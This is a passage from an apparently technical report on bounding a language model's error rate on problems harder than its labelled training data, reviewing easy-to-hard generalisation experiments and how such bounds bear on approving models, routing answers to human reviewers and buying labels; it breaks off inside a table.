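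They also describe a second condition, from the statistician Ben Hansen. For the exam, it means the summary has to contain everything that affects the model's error rate. Checking this requires labels on the hard problems. Without them, a compressed description can hide a change in the answers, as it did in the apple problems.

### Which training data count

A language model is trained in several stages on different data, and the easy labelled set is usually the last and smallest. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) controlled some of these stages using a program that writes grade-school word problems with a chosen number of arithmetic operations. They first trained an existing mathematics model on 2,000 problems at each of several lengths, which they call mid-training, and then on problems of a single length.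 The test set had 50 problems at each length from 2 to 20 operations.

If each length is a kind of problem, the design determines how much of the test set is uncovered.

| Training data counted | Lengths covered | *u* |
|---|---|---|
| Final stage only, 6 operations | 1 of 19 | 94.7% |
| Final stage and mid-training on 2 to 6 operations | 5 of 19 | 73.7% |
| Final stage and mid-training on 2 to 8 operations | 7 of 19 | 63.2% |
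| All of these and the model's original training | unknown | 0 to 63.2% |

The last row usually applies to commercial models. Their original training, or *pretraining*, covers a large share of the public web, including olympiad solutions and university textbooks, so they may have learned from hard problems that the easy labelled set lacks.

Pretraining does not lower *u*, because the risk bound is derived for a fixed model from its measured losses on labelled problems, regardless of how the model acquired its skill. A model pretrained on thousands of worked proofs may well do better at level 6, but if the developer's labels stop at level 5, *u* is still 0.20. Only training stages with problems on which the developer can mark the model can lower it.

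Hard problems with trustworthy answers that a developer finds in the pretraining data would make a poor test, because the model may have memorised them. If it solves 90 percent of 500 level 6 problems that it saw in pretraining, its error rate on new level 6 problems could still be far above 10 percent, and the bound depends on the rate on new ones. The losses on worksheet problems should likewise be measured on problems that the developer kept out of training.

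Pretraining matters more for interpreting experiments. A model that trains on easy problems and then does well on hard ones may be extending what it learned from the easy set, or it may be using hard problems from pretraining. Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee their test questions were new to the models, and that removing the doubt would take test sets collected after every model's pretraining had ended. A good result on old hard problems is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do on kinds of problem that nobody has solved in public.

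The bound also depends on where the covered lengths fall. Suppose mid-training covers 2 to 8 operations and the final stage uses 14 instead of 6. Lengths 9 to 13 and 15 to 20 are uncovered, so *u* is 57.9 percent. Under monotonicity, however, the error rate measured at 14 operations is an upper bound on the rate at 9 to 13. Only lengths 15 to 20, or 31.6 percent of the test, must then be counted entirely as errors.

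### Why samples cannot settle the value

As earlier examples showed, a kind of problem missing from a sample may be one the source cannot produce or one it produces only rarely. A larger sample does not settle which is true.

No method that uses only samples can show that *u* is above zero. Suppose one source can never produce level 6, and a second source is the same except that one problem in 100,000 comes from the target. The second source gives every target problem some positive probability, so its *u* is zero. Yet 99 percent of samples of 1,000 from the second source contain no problems from the target, and such a sample looks just like one from the first source. A method that reliably reported a positive *u* for the first source would therefore also report it for the second, where it is wrong. Collecting a million source problems does not help, because the same argument works with one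 problem in 100 million.

If the developer has a list of kinds, samples can show that *u* is small. A single level 5 problem among the worksheets proves that the source can produce level 5. So the target share of all kinds missing from the source sample is an upper limit on *u*, apart from the sampling error in measuring that share. A guarantee needs such an upper limit.

Switching to the second source moves *u* from 0.20 to zero, although a developer with 1,000 labels knows as little about level 6 as before. A bound that caps the density ratio avoids this jump. With a cap of 10, the switch changes the full-loss charge by at most 0.0001. Limits on the density ratio can also have testable consequences. D'Amour and colleagues note that data can give one-sided confidence limits on the best overlap a population allows.

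### Usable substitutes

The simplest substitute for *u* is the share of target problems whose kind never appears in the source sample. One can estimate it by sorting a random sample of target problems into kinds, counting the problems of unseen kinds and calculating a binomial confidence interval. If 200 of 1,000 problems are of unseen kinds, the 95 percent interval is 17.6 to 22.6 percent. With 20 of 100, the interval is about 13 to 29 percent. With none of 100, the share is at most about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence.

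This share can be too high if the source sample is small. In the six-level example, 61 percent of samples of 50 worksheet problems contain no level 5 problem, and the count then gives 0.50 instead of 0.20. The share is too low if the kinds of problem are too broad. If half of the exam's level 5 problems need a technique that no worksheet uses, the true *u* is 0.35, but sorting by level still gives 0.20.

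Another approach is to train a classifier to tell source problems from target problems, which requires no answer keys. If the best possible classifier has accuracy *a* on an even mix of the two, the total variation distance between them is 2*a* − 1, and *u* is at most this distance. In the six-level example, the best accuracy is 80 percent, so the distance is 0.60, three times *u*. The distance overestimates *u* because the classifier also uses levels that appear on the worksheets but are rarer there than in the target.

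A real classifier is less accurate than the best possible one, which lowers the figure, possibly below *u*. High accuracy therefore shows that overlap is poor, but a weak classifier can have low accuracy even when overlap is poor. D'Amour and colleagues showed that if some classifier is right 95 percent of the time, at most half of all problems can have between a 10 and a 90 percent probability of coming from the target. At 99 percent accuracy, at most a tenth can.

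Causal researchers often plot a classifier's estimated probabilities for each group and look for overlap. Lei, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free Assessment of Population Overlap in Observational Studies*, warn that this can mislead. In an abstract of the same work, Lei says the approach is meaningful only if the classifier's statistical model is correct. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) gives an example of a good plot, with estimated probabilities from 0.044 to 0.759 in a health dataset, but calls it "reassuring rather than conclusive" because a single score cannot show that every region contains both groups. A gap in such a plot is not conclusive either, since chance or an overfitted classifier can produce one.

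A third substitute checks whether target problems fall within the range of the source sample. *The Role of Distributional Overlap on the Precision Gain of Bounds* (2021) uses such an index for generalising from an experiment to a population. The index is the share of the population whose scores lie between the sample's 5th and 95th percentiles. If the population matched the sample exactly, a tenth of it would still fall outside this range, so the index would understate the overlap. But it also counts any gap inside the range as covered.

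The three substitutes give different answers for the six-level example, where *u* is 0.20 and the source sample is large.

| Substitute | Value | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Share of target in unseen levels | 0.20 | Too high with few source problems, too low with broad kinds |
| Share of target outside the 5th to 95th percentile of the source | 0.50 | Too high when the source has rare hard problems, too low when it has gaps |
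| 2*a* − 1 for the best classifier | 0.60 | Too high, but a weak classifier can make it too low |

Range checks work much worse when there are many features. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) describes King and Zeng's version, which counts a case as covered if it lies inside the convex hull of the observed cases, the smallest convex region that contains them all. Estimates inside the hull interpolate between observed cases. According to the paper, this criterion is hard to meet even with a moderate number of features. With 1,000 independent features and 1,000 source problems, about 86 percent of new problems from the same source fall outside the sample's range on at least one feature, and so outside the hull. A developer using this check would therefore find most of the exam uncovered even if it had the same mix of problems as the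 worksheets.

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) tests for shifts that could hurt a particular model. The method trains new classifiers to agree with the model on its training data and disagree with it as often as possible on the target. If they disagree with it much more on the target than on new source data, the training labels don't determine the target answers. In the apple problems, the pupil who adds would reveal the shift by disagreeing with the one who reads. The test works with as few as ten target examples, though Ginsberg and colleagues caution that tests on compressed features can't be guaranteed to catch every shift. It doesn't estimate *u*, and the amount of disagreement depends on the kind of classifier. A large enough network could disagree on almost every uncovered problem and on many covered ones.

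### Lost accuracy on rare and unseen cases

The work that comes closest to measuring the effect of uncovered problems on real data breaks down a model's loss of accuracy instead. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, start from a *shared distribution*, which gives most weight to cases that are common in both source and target. If a case has probability *p* under the source and *q* under the target, its weight is proportional to *pq*/(*p* + *q*). The difference between source and target error is then the sum of three terms:

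1. the rise in error from the source to the shared distribution, with the source's answers;
2. the change in error on the shared distribution when the target's answers replace the source's;
3. the rise in error from the shared distribution to the target, with the target's answers.

The third term reflects cases that are rare or absent in the source. In the six-level example, the model's error rate is 4.3 percent on the source and 6.2 percent on the shared distribution, so the first term is 1.9 points. The second term is zero under covariate shift. The third ranges from 3.2 to 23.2 points, depending on how the model does on level 6, even though *u* stays at 0.20.

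The measured values below are in percentage points of accuracy. The first three rows are for predicting employment from US census data, with shifts that Cai and colleagues partly constructed. The last two are for classifying land use from satellite images, with those from before 2013 as the source and those from 2016 onwards as the target.

| Shift | Harder mix of shared cases | Changed answers | Rare or unseen cases |
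|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education omitted | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| People up to age 25 only, to everyone | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Extra people up to age 25, to everyone | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Satellite images, features made alike | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

The two age rows show that these figures don't measure the share of test cases outside the training data. In the third row, the training data include people of every age, but the last term is still 5.15 points because it counts cases that are merely rarer in training. In the second row, the training data exclude everyone over 25, well over half of the population, but the last term is only 17.21 points. The model's error rate on everyone was 34 percent, so a bound that counted all the people over 25 as errors would have been far too high.

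The breakdown helps choose a remedy. Where older people were missing, new data from all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66 to 73 percent. Where they were only under-represented, reweighting the existing data raised it from 69 to 80 percent. For Maryland, adding education as a feature raised accuracy from 61 to 70 percent.

The satellite rows are evidence that compression can hide a change in answers. The method in the last row trains a network to produce features that make source and target images hard to tell apart. Compared with ordinary training, it shrinks the first and last terms together from 7.44 points to 1.74. But the changed-answers term grows from about zero to 5.29, so the total loss of accuracy falls only from 7.4 points to 7.0. Someone who judged coverage by the overlap of these features would conclude that the shift had mostly gone away.

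The method cannot be used for most hard mathematics, for two reasons. It needs labels from the target, which the developer lacks. It also requires some shared support, as Cai and colleagues state, so the breakdown is not valid for a model trained on three-step problems and tested on five-step problems.

There appears to be no published estimate of *u* for a difficulty shift in language models, though a brief search could have missed one. The nearest figures follow from an experiment's design, such as 55 percent for MATH when the description includes difficulty level, or 63 to 95 percent for word problems of up to 20 operations. Estimating *u* for a real exam would require a list of problem kinds that experts accept as fine enough, a large sample of the easy labelled problems, and someone to sort a few hundred exam questions by kind. That person would have to solve the questions only if their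 kind depends on the method of solution, as it often does in hard mathematics.

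## What trained models do on problems harder than their training data

If an experimenter trains a model on the easy problems in a split and tests it only on the hard ones, *u* is 1 and the worst-case bound is 100 percent error, which no result can exceed. The useful measurements are how far the error falls below 100 percent and how much of the success comes from training on the easy problems.

Answering the second question requires an *untrained baseline*, the same model before the experiment's own training. The name is a little misleading because the developer has already pretrained this model and usually taught it to follow instructions.

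### The optimistic results of 2024

Hase and colleagues trained some models on easy problems and others on hard problems from the same subject, then tested both on the hard ones. They did this by fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's parameters on example answers, by putting examples in the prompt, and by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. According to a review by Kordi and colleagues, the two groups often did about equally well. When the split is by school grade or expert rating, the hard questions have a grade or rating that none of the easy training questions have, so *u* is 1 and the bound allows a model trained on the easy questions to get every hard question wrong.

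*Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, by Sun and colleagues, withheld the solutions to levels 4 and 5 of MATH. On those two levels *u* is 1, and on all of MATH it is a little over 0.5. Models trained to write solutions on the easy levels did not necessarily do well on the hard ones, but reward models, which score solutions, could. With reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, training on easy tasks alone could beat training on all tasks.

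These papers suggested that counting every problem outside the training support as an error is far too severe, though other researchers disagreed at the time. Ding and colleagues (2024) found that models generalised best to problems about as difficult as their training data, and less well as the difference in difficulty grew. Pikus and colleagues (2025) got their best results by training on the hardest problems.

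If a model scores the same after training on easy problems as after training on hard ones, either the easy problems taught it nearly everything the hard ones would have, or neither kind taught it much and both scores reflect what it could do beforehand. Only a comparison with the untrained baseline can distinguish these two cases.

### Training on one tenth of the difficulty range

Kordi and colleagues tested the optimistic view with finer splits. For each of their six test sets, they fine-tuned a model on one of the ten bins of their model-based difficulty scale, tested it on the other nine, and repeated this for every bin. They used seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. No test bin overlaps the training bin, so *u* is 1 on this scale.

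The gains were largest in the bins next to the training bin and shrank as the gap widened. At large gaps, accuracy could fall below the untrained baseline, whether the model had trained on easier or harder questions. On MMLU-Pro, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest bin did well on the neighbouring easy bins, but its performance declined quickly from the middle of the scale up. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training on one bin barely changed accuracy on the others. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved moderately across bins, but the Llama models mostly did not.

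Kordi and colleagues think that earlier work overestimated generalisation because the easy and hard sets overlapped in how difficult they were for models. Their MATH questions all come from level 5, so *u* is 0 on MATH's difficulty scale and 1 on their scale of difficulty for models.

Small bins and a short answer limit may have made generalisation look worse than it is. Each bin holds a tenth of a test set, from about 76 questions for MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, to about 1,200 for MMLU-Pro. Kordi and colleagues left two smaller test sets out of their main results because models showed no clear sign of learning from fewer than 55 questions, and 76 is not many more. They also limited each answer to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, which is short for a hard mathematics problem.

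The style of the training answers also matters. When Kordi and colleagues first fine-tuned models on the answers or solutions that come with MATH, every model did worse than its untrained baseline, so they replaced the solutions with correct ones written by models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, saw the same effect when the test problems were no harder than the training problems. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH questions and bare answers cut its accuracy on the MATH test from 62.2 to 17.2 percent. A drop below the baseline is therefore not always due to a gap in difficulty.

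### Training on one level of mathematics

Chen and colleagues report the most complete numbers for comparing a bound with measured errors. They used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort mathematics problems into five levels. Level 1 problems take one or two steps with a basic formula, and level 5 problems require reasoning from first principles, such as constructing a proof. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on one level at a time. The test set had equal numbers of problems from each level.

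After training on level 1, the smaller model scored 97.5 percent on level 1 and 32.5 percent on level 5. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model relies on shallow heuristics that fail on harder problems.

However, the untrained model scored 92.5 percent on level 1 and only 22.5 percent on level 5, so the gap between levels existed before training. Training on easy problems made it slightly smaller.

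In the table, level 1 is the source, and the bound is calculated from the model's error there. On the whole test, *u* is 0.80, and the model's mistakes on level 1 add 0.5 points to the bound.

| Model trained on level 1 | Test problems | *u* | Error the bound allows | Error after training | Error of untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | All five levels | 0.80 | 80.5% | 28.0% | 31.0% |
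| 7 billion parameters | All five levels | 0.80 | 80.5% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| 3 billion parameters | Level 5 only | 1 | 100% | 67.5% | 77.5% |
| 7 billion parameters | Level 5 only | 1 | 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The bound is about three to four times the measured error on the whole test. On level 5 alone, it is one and a half to two times the measured error.

Training on level 1 added little to the models' success on levels 2 to 5. The scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 problems per level, or 160 across these four levels. The smaller model solved 101 of the 160 before training and 105 after. The larger model solved 119 both before and after. The counts after training may be too high, because Chen and colleagues chose which saved version of each model to report by its score on this same test.

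The 10-point improvement on level 5 comes from solving 13 of the 40 problems instead of 9. The 95 percent confidence interval for 13 correct answers runs from about 19 to 49 percent, so the improvement could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues also tested the models on problems from the training collection, apparently 200 per level. On level 5 of that set, the small model scored 43.5 percent before training on level 1 and 41.0 percent after. The untrained model's level 5 score thus depends heavily on which problems are in the test, and the gain from training on easy problems disappears on the second set.

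Reinforcement learning added little in this study, even when Chen and colleagues trained the small model directly on the MATH test problems. Its accuracy rose from 62.2 to 64.6 percent, the same as when it trained on the official training set. The experiment is good evidence that training on easy problems rarely causes total failure, but it provides little evidence about how far a skill would carry over to harder problems if the model had really learned it from the easy ones.

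Varying the topic instead of the difficulty produced a similar pattern. The models trained on 2,000 problems with similar wording and content, and were tested on five groups of 80 problems at increasing distance from the training problems. The larger model gained 7.25 points on the closest group and lost 2.5 on the most distant. The smaller one gained 2.25 and lost 3.75.

In both studies, a model performs about as well on problems far from its training data as it did before the training, or a little worse. So instead of counting every uncovered problem as an error, a developer could assume that the model's error on these problems is at most a few points higher than it was before the training. But measuring that earlier error requires answers to the uncovered problems, and success on old competition problems is a poor guide to success on new kinds.

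### A test of the smoothness assumption

The same scores show whether the assumptions from earlier sections would have given valid bounds. Suppose a developer can mark a model's answers to levels 1 to 4 but not level 5, and each level makes up a fifth of the exam, so *u* is 0.20. The developer could use the missing-at-random assumption, or assume smoothness with the largest rise between marked levels as the cap. For the models trained on level 1, the table compares each method's result with the measured error.

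| Model and test set | Missing at random | Smoothness | Measured error | Full-loss bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, balanced test | 18.1% | 23.0% | 28.0% | 34.5% |
| 7 billion, balanced test | 13.8% | 17.5% | 21.0% | 31.0% |
| 3 billion, training collection | 20.9% | 26.3% | 28.5% | 36.7% |
| 7 billion, training collection | 14.8% | 19.0% | 21.4% | 31.8% |

The measured error is above the smoothness limit in all four rows. For the small model on the balanced test, the error rate rises by at most 15 points between neighbouring levels up to level 4, but by 40 points from level 4 to level 5. Sampling error may explain part of the excess, and the four rows are not independent tests because they come from only two models. Still, the definition of the levels gives a reason to expect a jump, since problems up to level 4 mostly need existing formulas and theories, while level 5 problems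 require proofs and counterexamples.

The error rate rises at each step in every row, so monotonicity holds and gives a valid lower limit of 20.0 percent for the first row.

The full-loss bound holds in every row and exceeds the measured error by 6.5 to 10.4 points. The excess is modest because only a fifth of the exam is uncovered. Neither of the other two methods gives a valid upper limit in this example. The table ignores sampling error in the marked levels, which a developer would have to add.

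### Planning tasks above a size limit

The best evidence that training on easy problems can help on uncovered ones comes from *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*. Its main task is to find the shortest time needed to finish a set of steps, such as making a salad, when some steps can happen at once and others have to wait. The answer is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. The experimenters measured each task's complexity by counting its steps and the dependencies between them.

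Qwen models were trained on the 802 of 1,364 tasks with a complexity of 14 or less. The test set of 225 tasks was matched by complexity to the full set of 1,364, so about 41 percent of the test should lie above the limit. On the complexity scale, *u* is therefore about 0.41, and the bound on the error rate is at least 41 percent even for a model that solves every task within the limit.

Reinforcement learning, training on a stronger model's reasoning, and training on the model's own correct reasoning all raised accuracy on tasks above the limit. The fourth method, fine-tuning on answers without reasoning, did not, and it had also damaged the models in the MATH experiment.

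Smoothness is most plausible when, as here, a harder task requires the same procedure with more steps. Training on easy problems added little on the level 5 problems of Chen and colleagues, which require a different kind of reasoning.

The planning models did much worse when the wording changed. The experimenters wrote each task in ordinary English, as a list of numbered nodes and links, and as a computer program. A small model trained only on the node lists did not recognise the same structure in English and added up the times of all the steps. One task was to go fishing for the first time, where a person can buy the rod and the bait at the same time. The correct answer is 80 minutes, but adding up every step gives 85. This method gives the right answer whenever the steps have to happen one after another, so a test made up of such tasks would not reveal the error.

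The same paper also has a case where a bound with a poorly chosen description would have been wrong. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on program versions of hard MATH problems solved 58.5 percent of the test problems when they were written as programs, but only 24.0 percent when they were written in English. If the description of a problem includes its format, the English problems are uncovered, so *u* is 1 and the bound is 100 percent. If the description includes only the underlying mathematics, *u* is zero and the bound is 41.5 percent, the error measured on the program versions. The true error on the English versions was 76 percent. The second bound fails because the model's loss depends on the format, which the description leaves out.

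### Learning from a teacher model

Training on easy problems can be enough when the supervision carries more information than a right answer. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes its own solution and a teacher model provides its probabilities for each token. Students reached almost the same final accuracy whether they trained on 25,000 problems that the teacher always solved, 25,000 that it never solved in four attempts, or 25,000 chosen at random. Training on grade-school problems from GSM8K gave over 80 percent of the improvement from the usual training set.

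A teacher's choices pass on its way of reasoning to the student, including skills the teacher learned from hard problems, whichever problems the student practises on. A developer who wants a model to solve problems too hard for anyone to mark has no such teacher, so learning from a teacher's choices is no substitute for labels on easy problems.

The same study also includes error rates close to the worst case. In one run, a 1.5-billion-parameter student was trained only on problems it already solved in all four attempts. It then scored 89.7 percent on a set of 500 MATH problems but 4.0 percent on a hard set of olympiad-style problems, an error rate of 96 percent. It did about as badly on the olympiad set after training on problems it never solved (4.4 percent) or training without any filter (4.7 percent).

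If problems are classified by whether the student reliably solves them, at most about 4 percent of the olympiad set is covered, so *u* is at least 0.96 and the full-loss bound is nearly exact. The bound is also nearly exact for the hardest questions on the scale of Kordi and colleagues, some of which no model in their data could answer. But it matches the errors partly because both scales sort questions by whether models fail on them.

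### Confident answers from the wrong rule

The proof that the bound is sharp uses an answer key that differs from the model's answer on every problem outside the training support. A model could realistically get all of these problems wrong if it had learned a rule that fits the easy problems but fails on the hard ones, like a pupil who adds whenever a problem contains the word "more".

Chen and colleagues built a test of this kind by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite MATH problems so that each one states a false rule and asks for the answer under that rule. One problem replaces the product in the usual formula for the number of divisors with a sum, which gives 5 for 12. The tested model found the prime factors correctly but ignored the new rule and answered 6.

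The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8 percent on the ordinary problems to 41.2 percent on the rewritten ones, and the smaller model's fell from 64.2 to 36.0 percent. If stating a false rule counts as a new kind of problem, *u* is 1 and the observed errors were 59 and 64 percent. Some of these errors come from faulty problems, since three doctoral students checked a sample and judged about 5 percent unsolvable. The models followed the wrong rule more than half the time, even though each problem states the right one. Chen and colleagues report no scores for the untrained models on this test, so it is unclear whether the mathematics training strengthened this habit.

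Canavan and colleagues looked for wrong rules in tests meant to resemble tasks that people cannot supervise. Their easy-to-hard method trains a linear probe to recognise true statements, using comparisons of two numbers, such as whether one is larger than the other. They then applied the probe to material including solutions to word problems, political statements, online comments and computer commands. The training data contained nothing like these, so *u* is 1. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which answered without writing out any reasoning.

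On computer commands, the probe did well in the larger model. Canavan and colleagues measured the chance that it ranked a random harmless sequence of commands above a random malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored 0.87 on the larger model and 0.67 on the smaller, so it ranked 13 and 33 percent of pairs wrongly, while the bound allowed an error rate of 100 percent. The other methods, which learn from unlabelled commands, scored at most 0.75 when 99 or 100 percent of those commands were harmless.

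The easy-to-hard probe did badly on a set of public statements by politicians and others, each labeled for factual accuracy and political leaning. The two labels are uncorrelated in this dataset. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, the predictions of every method except one family of combined probes agreed more with the political label than with the factual one.

On a yes-or-no task with balanced labels, a model that perfectly follows a rule uncorrelated with the correct one is still right about half the time. It would be wrong every time only if its rule always gave the opposite of the correct answer, as one of the rules in the square example does, and none of these experiments produced such a rule. On tasks with many possible answers, a rule can be wrong every time without being the reverse of the correct one. For example, a pupil who always adds will get every problem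 wrong on an exam that calls only for subtraction.

In a smaller experiment, Canavan and colleagues took pairs of solutions to a word problem, one right and one wrong, and added a line in which a character agrees with one of them, chosen at random. This hint lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its verb tense by less than 2.

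The models' scores also did not clearly show which questions they could not answer. On the mixture of word problems and political claims with no right answer, Canavan and colleagues checked whether scores were more extreme for the mathematics, as they should be if a method can recognise questions it cannot answer. They measured the mathematics questions' share of the variation in scores, where 50 percent would mean no difference in confidence. No easy-to-hard or unsupervised method reached 60 percent, although some ranked the mathematical solutions well. Canavan and colleagues caution that this mixture is unrealistic and that some methods responded to which dataset a question came from.

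## Whether the bound changes decisions about oversight

In most of the experiments that measured errors, the bound was well above the model's actual error rate. It can still be worth calculating if it changes a developer's decision about whether to approve a model, which answers people should check, or where to spend money on labels.

### Approving a model

Suppose a school will let a model answer a whole exam only if teachers can guarantee an error rate of at most *α*. The upper end of the interval is the error on covered problems plus the uncovered mass *u*, so even a model that makes no mistakes on covered problems meets the limit only if *u* is at most *α*. With a limit of 5 percent, at most one exam question in twenty can be of a kind that the worksheets never contain.

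In the six-level example, the interval for the error rate runs from 9.4 to 29.4 percent. A school with a limit below 9.4 percent should reject the model, because the mistakes at levels 1 to 5 already exceed the limit. A school with a limit of 29.4 percent or more can approve it. For limits in between, the data don't settle whether the model meets the limit. Someone who assumed that level 6 resembles the other levels would estimate an error rate of 11.75 percent and approve the model at any limit above that, so the bound changes the decision for limits between about 12 and 29 percent.

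Counting uncovered problems as errors matters most when the model is strong and the limit is strict. If the covered levels contributed only 0.01 to the bound and the limit were 0.05, the 0.20 added for uncovered levels would be the only obstacle to approval, and no improvement on easy problems could remove it.

The guarantee also assumes that the school knows the mix of problems on the exam, which is reasonable for an exam but not for a chatbot. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that a chatbot's future conversations need not follow an assumed probability distribution, because they depend on users' choices, the model's replies and the interface design. A claim about error rates therefore needs an argument that connects the evaluation data to later use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a system's own behaviour can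 change the situations it meets. If pupils find that the model handles level 5 well, they may bring it more level 6 problems. A rise in the level 6 share from 20 to 40 percent would raise the upper end from 0.294 to 0.47, even if the model stayed the same.

### Letting the model decline problems

A model that can leave some problems to people can meet a strict error limit with a larger uncovered mass, *u*. If a system must answer at least a share *β* of queries, with at most a share *α* of its answers wrong, Liu and colleagues put the largest tolerable *u* at 1 − (1 − *α*)*β*. This equals (1 − *β*) + *αβ*, the share of queries the system may decline plus the share it may answer wrongly. If it must answer 80 percent of queries with at most 5 percent errors, it may decline 20 percent of queries and answer 4 percent wrongly, so *u* can be at most 0.24. If it must answer every query, *u* can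 be at most 0.05.

Above this threshold, good models fail to get approval as often as bad ones. Liu and colleagues prove that if a model gets every uncovered problem wrong, any guarantee that it meets both limits is false. A procedure that may issue false guarantees at most 5 percent of the time must then withhold approval at least 95 percent of the time. The procedure has the same data if the model gets every uncovered problem right, so it withholds approval just as often.

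The threshold assumes that the system makes no mistakes on covered problems, and any such mistakes lower it. In one example from the same proof, the system must answer half of the queries and get at least half of those right, so the threshold is 0.75. A *u* of 0.60 is below this threshold, but if the system is wrong on half of the covered problems, up to 60 percent of its answers could be wrong, which is more than the requirement allows.

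The difference is large in the six-level example, where *u* is 0.20. The table gives the largest share of problems the system could be guaranteed to answer if it started with the levels where its error rate is lowest and answered only some of the problems in the last level it included.

| Limit on errors among answers | Share answered if levels 1 to 5 had no mistakes | Share answered with the measured error rates |
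|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 32% |
| 10% | 89% | 66% |
| 15% | 94% | 83% |
| 20% | 100% | 88% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% |

With a limit of 5 percent, the system has to stop partway through level 4, and with a limit of 10 percent, partway through level 5. It never reaches level 6, so counting all of level 6 as errors makes no difference unless the model performs better on level 6 than on the level where it stopped.

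Liu and colleagues also tried to certify a system on real questions. Their labelled source was SQuAD, which has reading questions about Wikipedia articles, and their target was NewsQA, which has questions about news stories. Before looking at any data, they required the system to answer at least 60 percent of the target questions with at most 10 percent of its answers wrong, and allowed a 5 percent chance of certifying a system wrongly. They ran their procedure 1,000 times with each of two language models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All 2,000 runs ended without certification because the error estimates were too high.

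The researchers later checked the NewsQA labels, which the procedure had not used, and found that the refusals were probably right. Llama could have answered about 5 percent of the questions, and DeepSeek about 21 percent, with at most 10 percent of answers wrong. A simpler method, which treats its estimates as exact, indicated success in 99.9 percent of the runs with Llama, but about 28 percent of the answers in those runs were wrong.

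The models' errors on covered questions were enough to cause these refusals. Uncovered mass played no part, because the theory assumes that *u* is zero. The procedure is also very cautious. In simulations it certified a system in only 8 of 1,024 settings, while a version with the exact density ratios did so in 583, and neither gave a false guarantee. The audit is evidence that a guarantee can be out of reach even with full coverage, but it does not test the effect of counting uncovered mass as full loss.

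*PQ learning*, named after the usual symbols for the source (P) and target (Q), is a general theory of how to decide which problems to decline. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, describe a learner that has labelled source problems and unlabelled target problems, and can decline any problem. It must make few errors on the target and decline few source problems. One method, much like the test by Ginsberg and colleagues, looks for rules that fit all the source labels but disagree with the model on the target, and declines the problems where they disagree, such as the apple problems that call for subtraction. Uncovered problems then count as unanswered instead of wrong, so they no longer add full loss to the bound, but people still have to handle them. The share declined on the target can be as large as the total variation distance plus a small margin.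 In the six-level example that distance is 0.60, three times *u*. The guarantee also requires the right rule to belong to a known class. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, report that earlier algorithms relied on computationally hard steps even for simple classes. They give efficient algorithms for classes such as linear classifiers and decision trees, which are much simpler than language models.

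### Sending answers to human reviewers

If reviewers check every level 6 answer and correct every wrong one, level 6 adds nothing to the error rate, and the upper end of the interval falls from 0.294 to 0.094. If they miss half of the wrong answers, the upper end is 0.194. If they replace the model's answers with their own and get 72 percent right, the highest accuracy that Hase and colleagues estimated for experts on the GPQA science questions, the upper end is 0.150. If they approve everything, it stays at 0.294, even though the school's records will show that someone checked every hard answer.

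The school cannot use reviewers' record on easier problems to infer how many mistakes they will miss at level 6. A teacher who spots every slip in a quadratic may overlook a false step in a long proof. Measuring the miss rate directly requires level 6 answers known to be right or wrong, which the school lacked to begin with.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, face a similar problem with a training method in which two AI systems argue and a simulated human judge picks the winner. They suggest comparing human judgements with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but warn that the result may not carry over to fields where nobody can check the answers. They worry mainly about systematic errors, such as shared biases, because random errors should average out over training. Errors in an exam don't average out this way, so every mistake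 a reviewer misses stays in the final answers.

The bound can also help a school with few reviewers decide which answers to check. Suppose the reviewers have time for a tenth of all answers and never make mistakes. The upper end falls to 0.194 if they check only level 6 answers, to 0.265 if they check answers at random, and to 0.274 if they check only level 5 answers.

Checking level 6 first is best in the worst case, but it may not remove the most mistakes. Suppose the model gets 30 percent of answers wrong at level 6 and 20 percent wrong at level 5, and reviewers catch half of the mistakes at level 6 and 95 percent of those at level 5. Checking 100 answers at level 6 then removes about 15 mistakes, while checking 100 at level 5 removes about 19. The upper end still falls faster with reviews at level 6, because the calculation allows for every answer there to be wrong.

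### Buying labels for hard problems

Suppose the school instead pays experts to solve 100 randomly chosen level 6 problems and finds that the model got 30 wrong. The exact 95 percent interval for its error rate at level 6 is 21 to 40 percent. Level 6 can then add at most about 0.08 to the target error rate instead of 0.20, and the interval for the whole exam narrows from 0.094–0.294 to 0.136–0.174. The next table shows how the upper end changes with the number of labels if the model gets 30 percent wrong in every case, ignoring sampling error in the covered levels.

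| Level 6 labels | Model's mistakes | Upper limit on level 6 error rate | Most that level 6 can add | Upper end of interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
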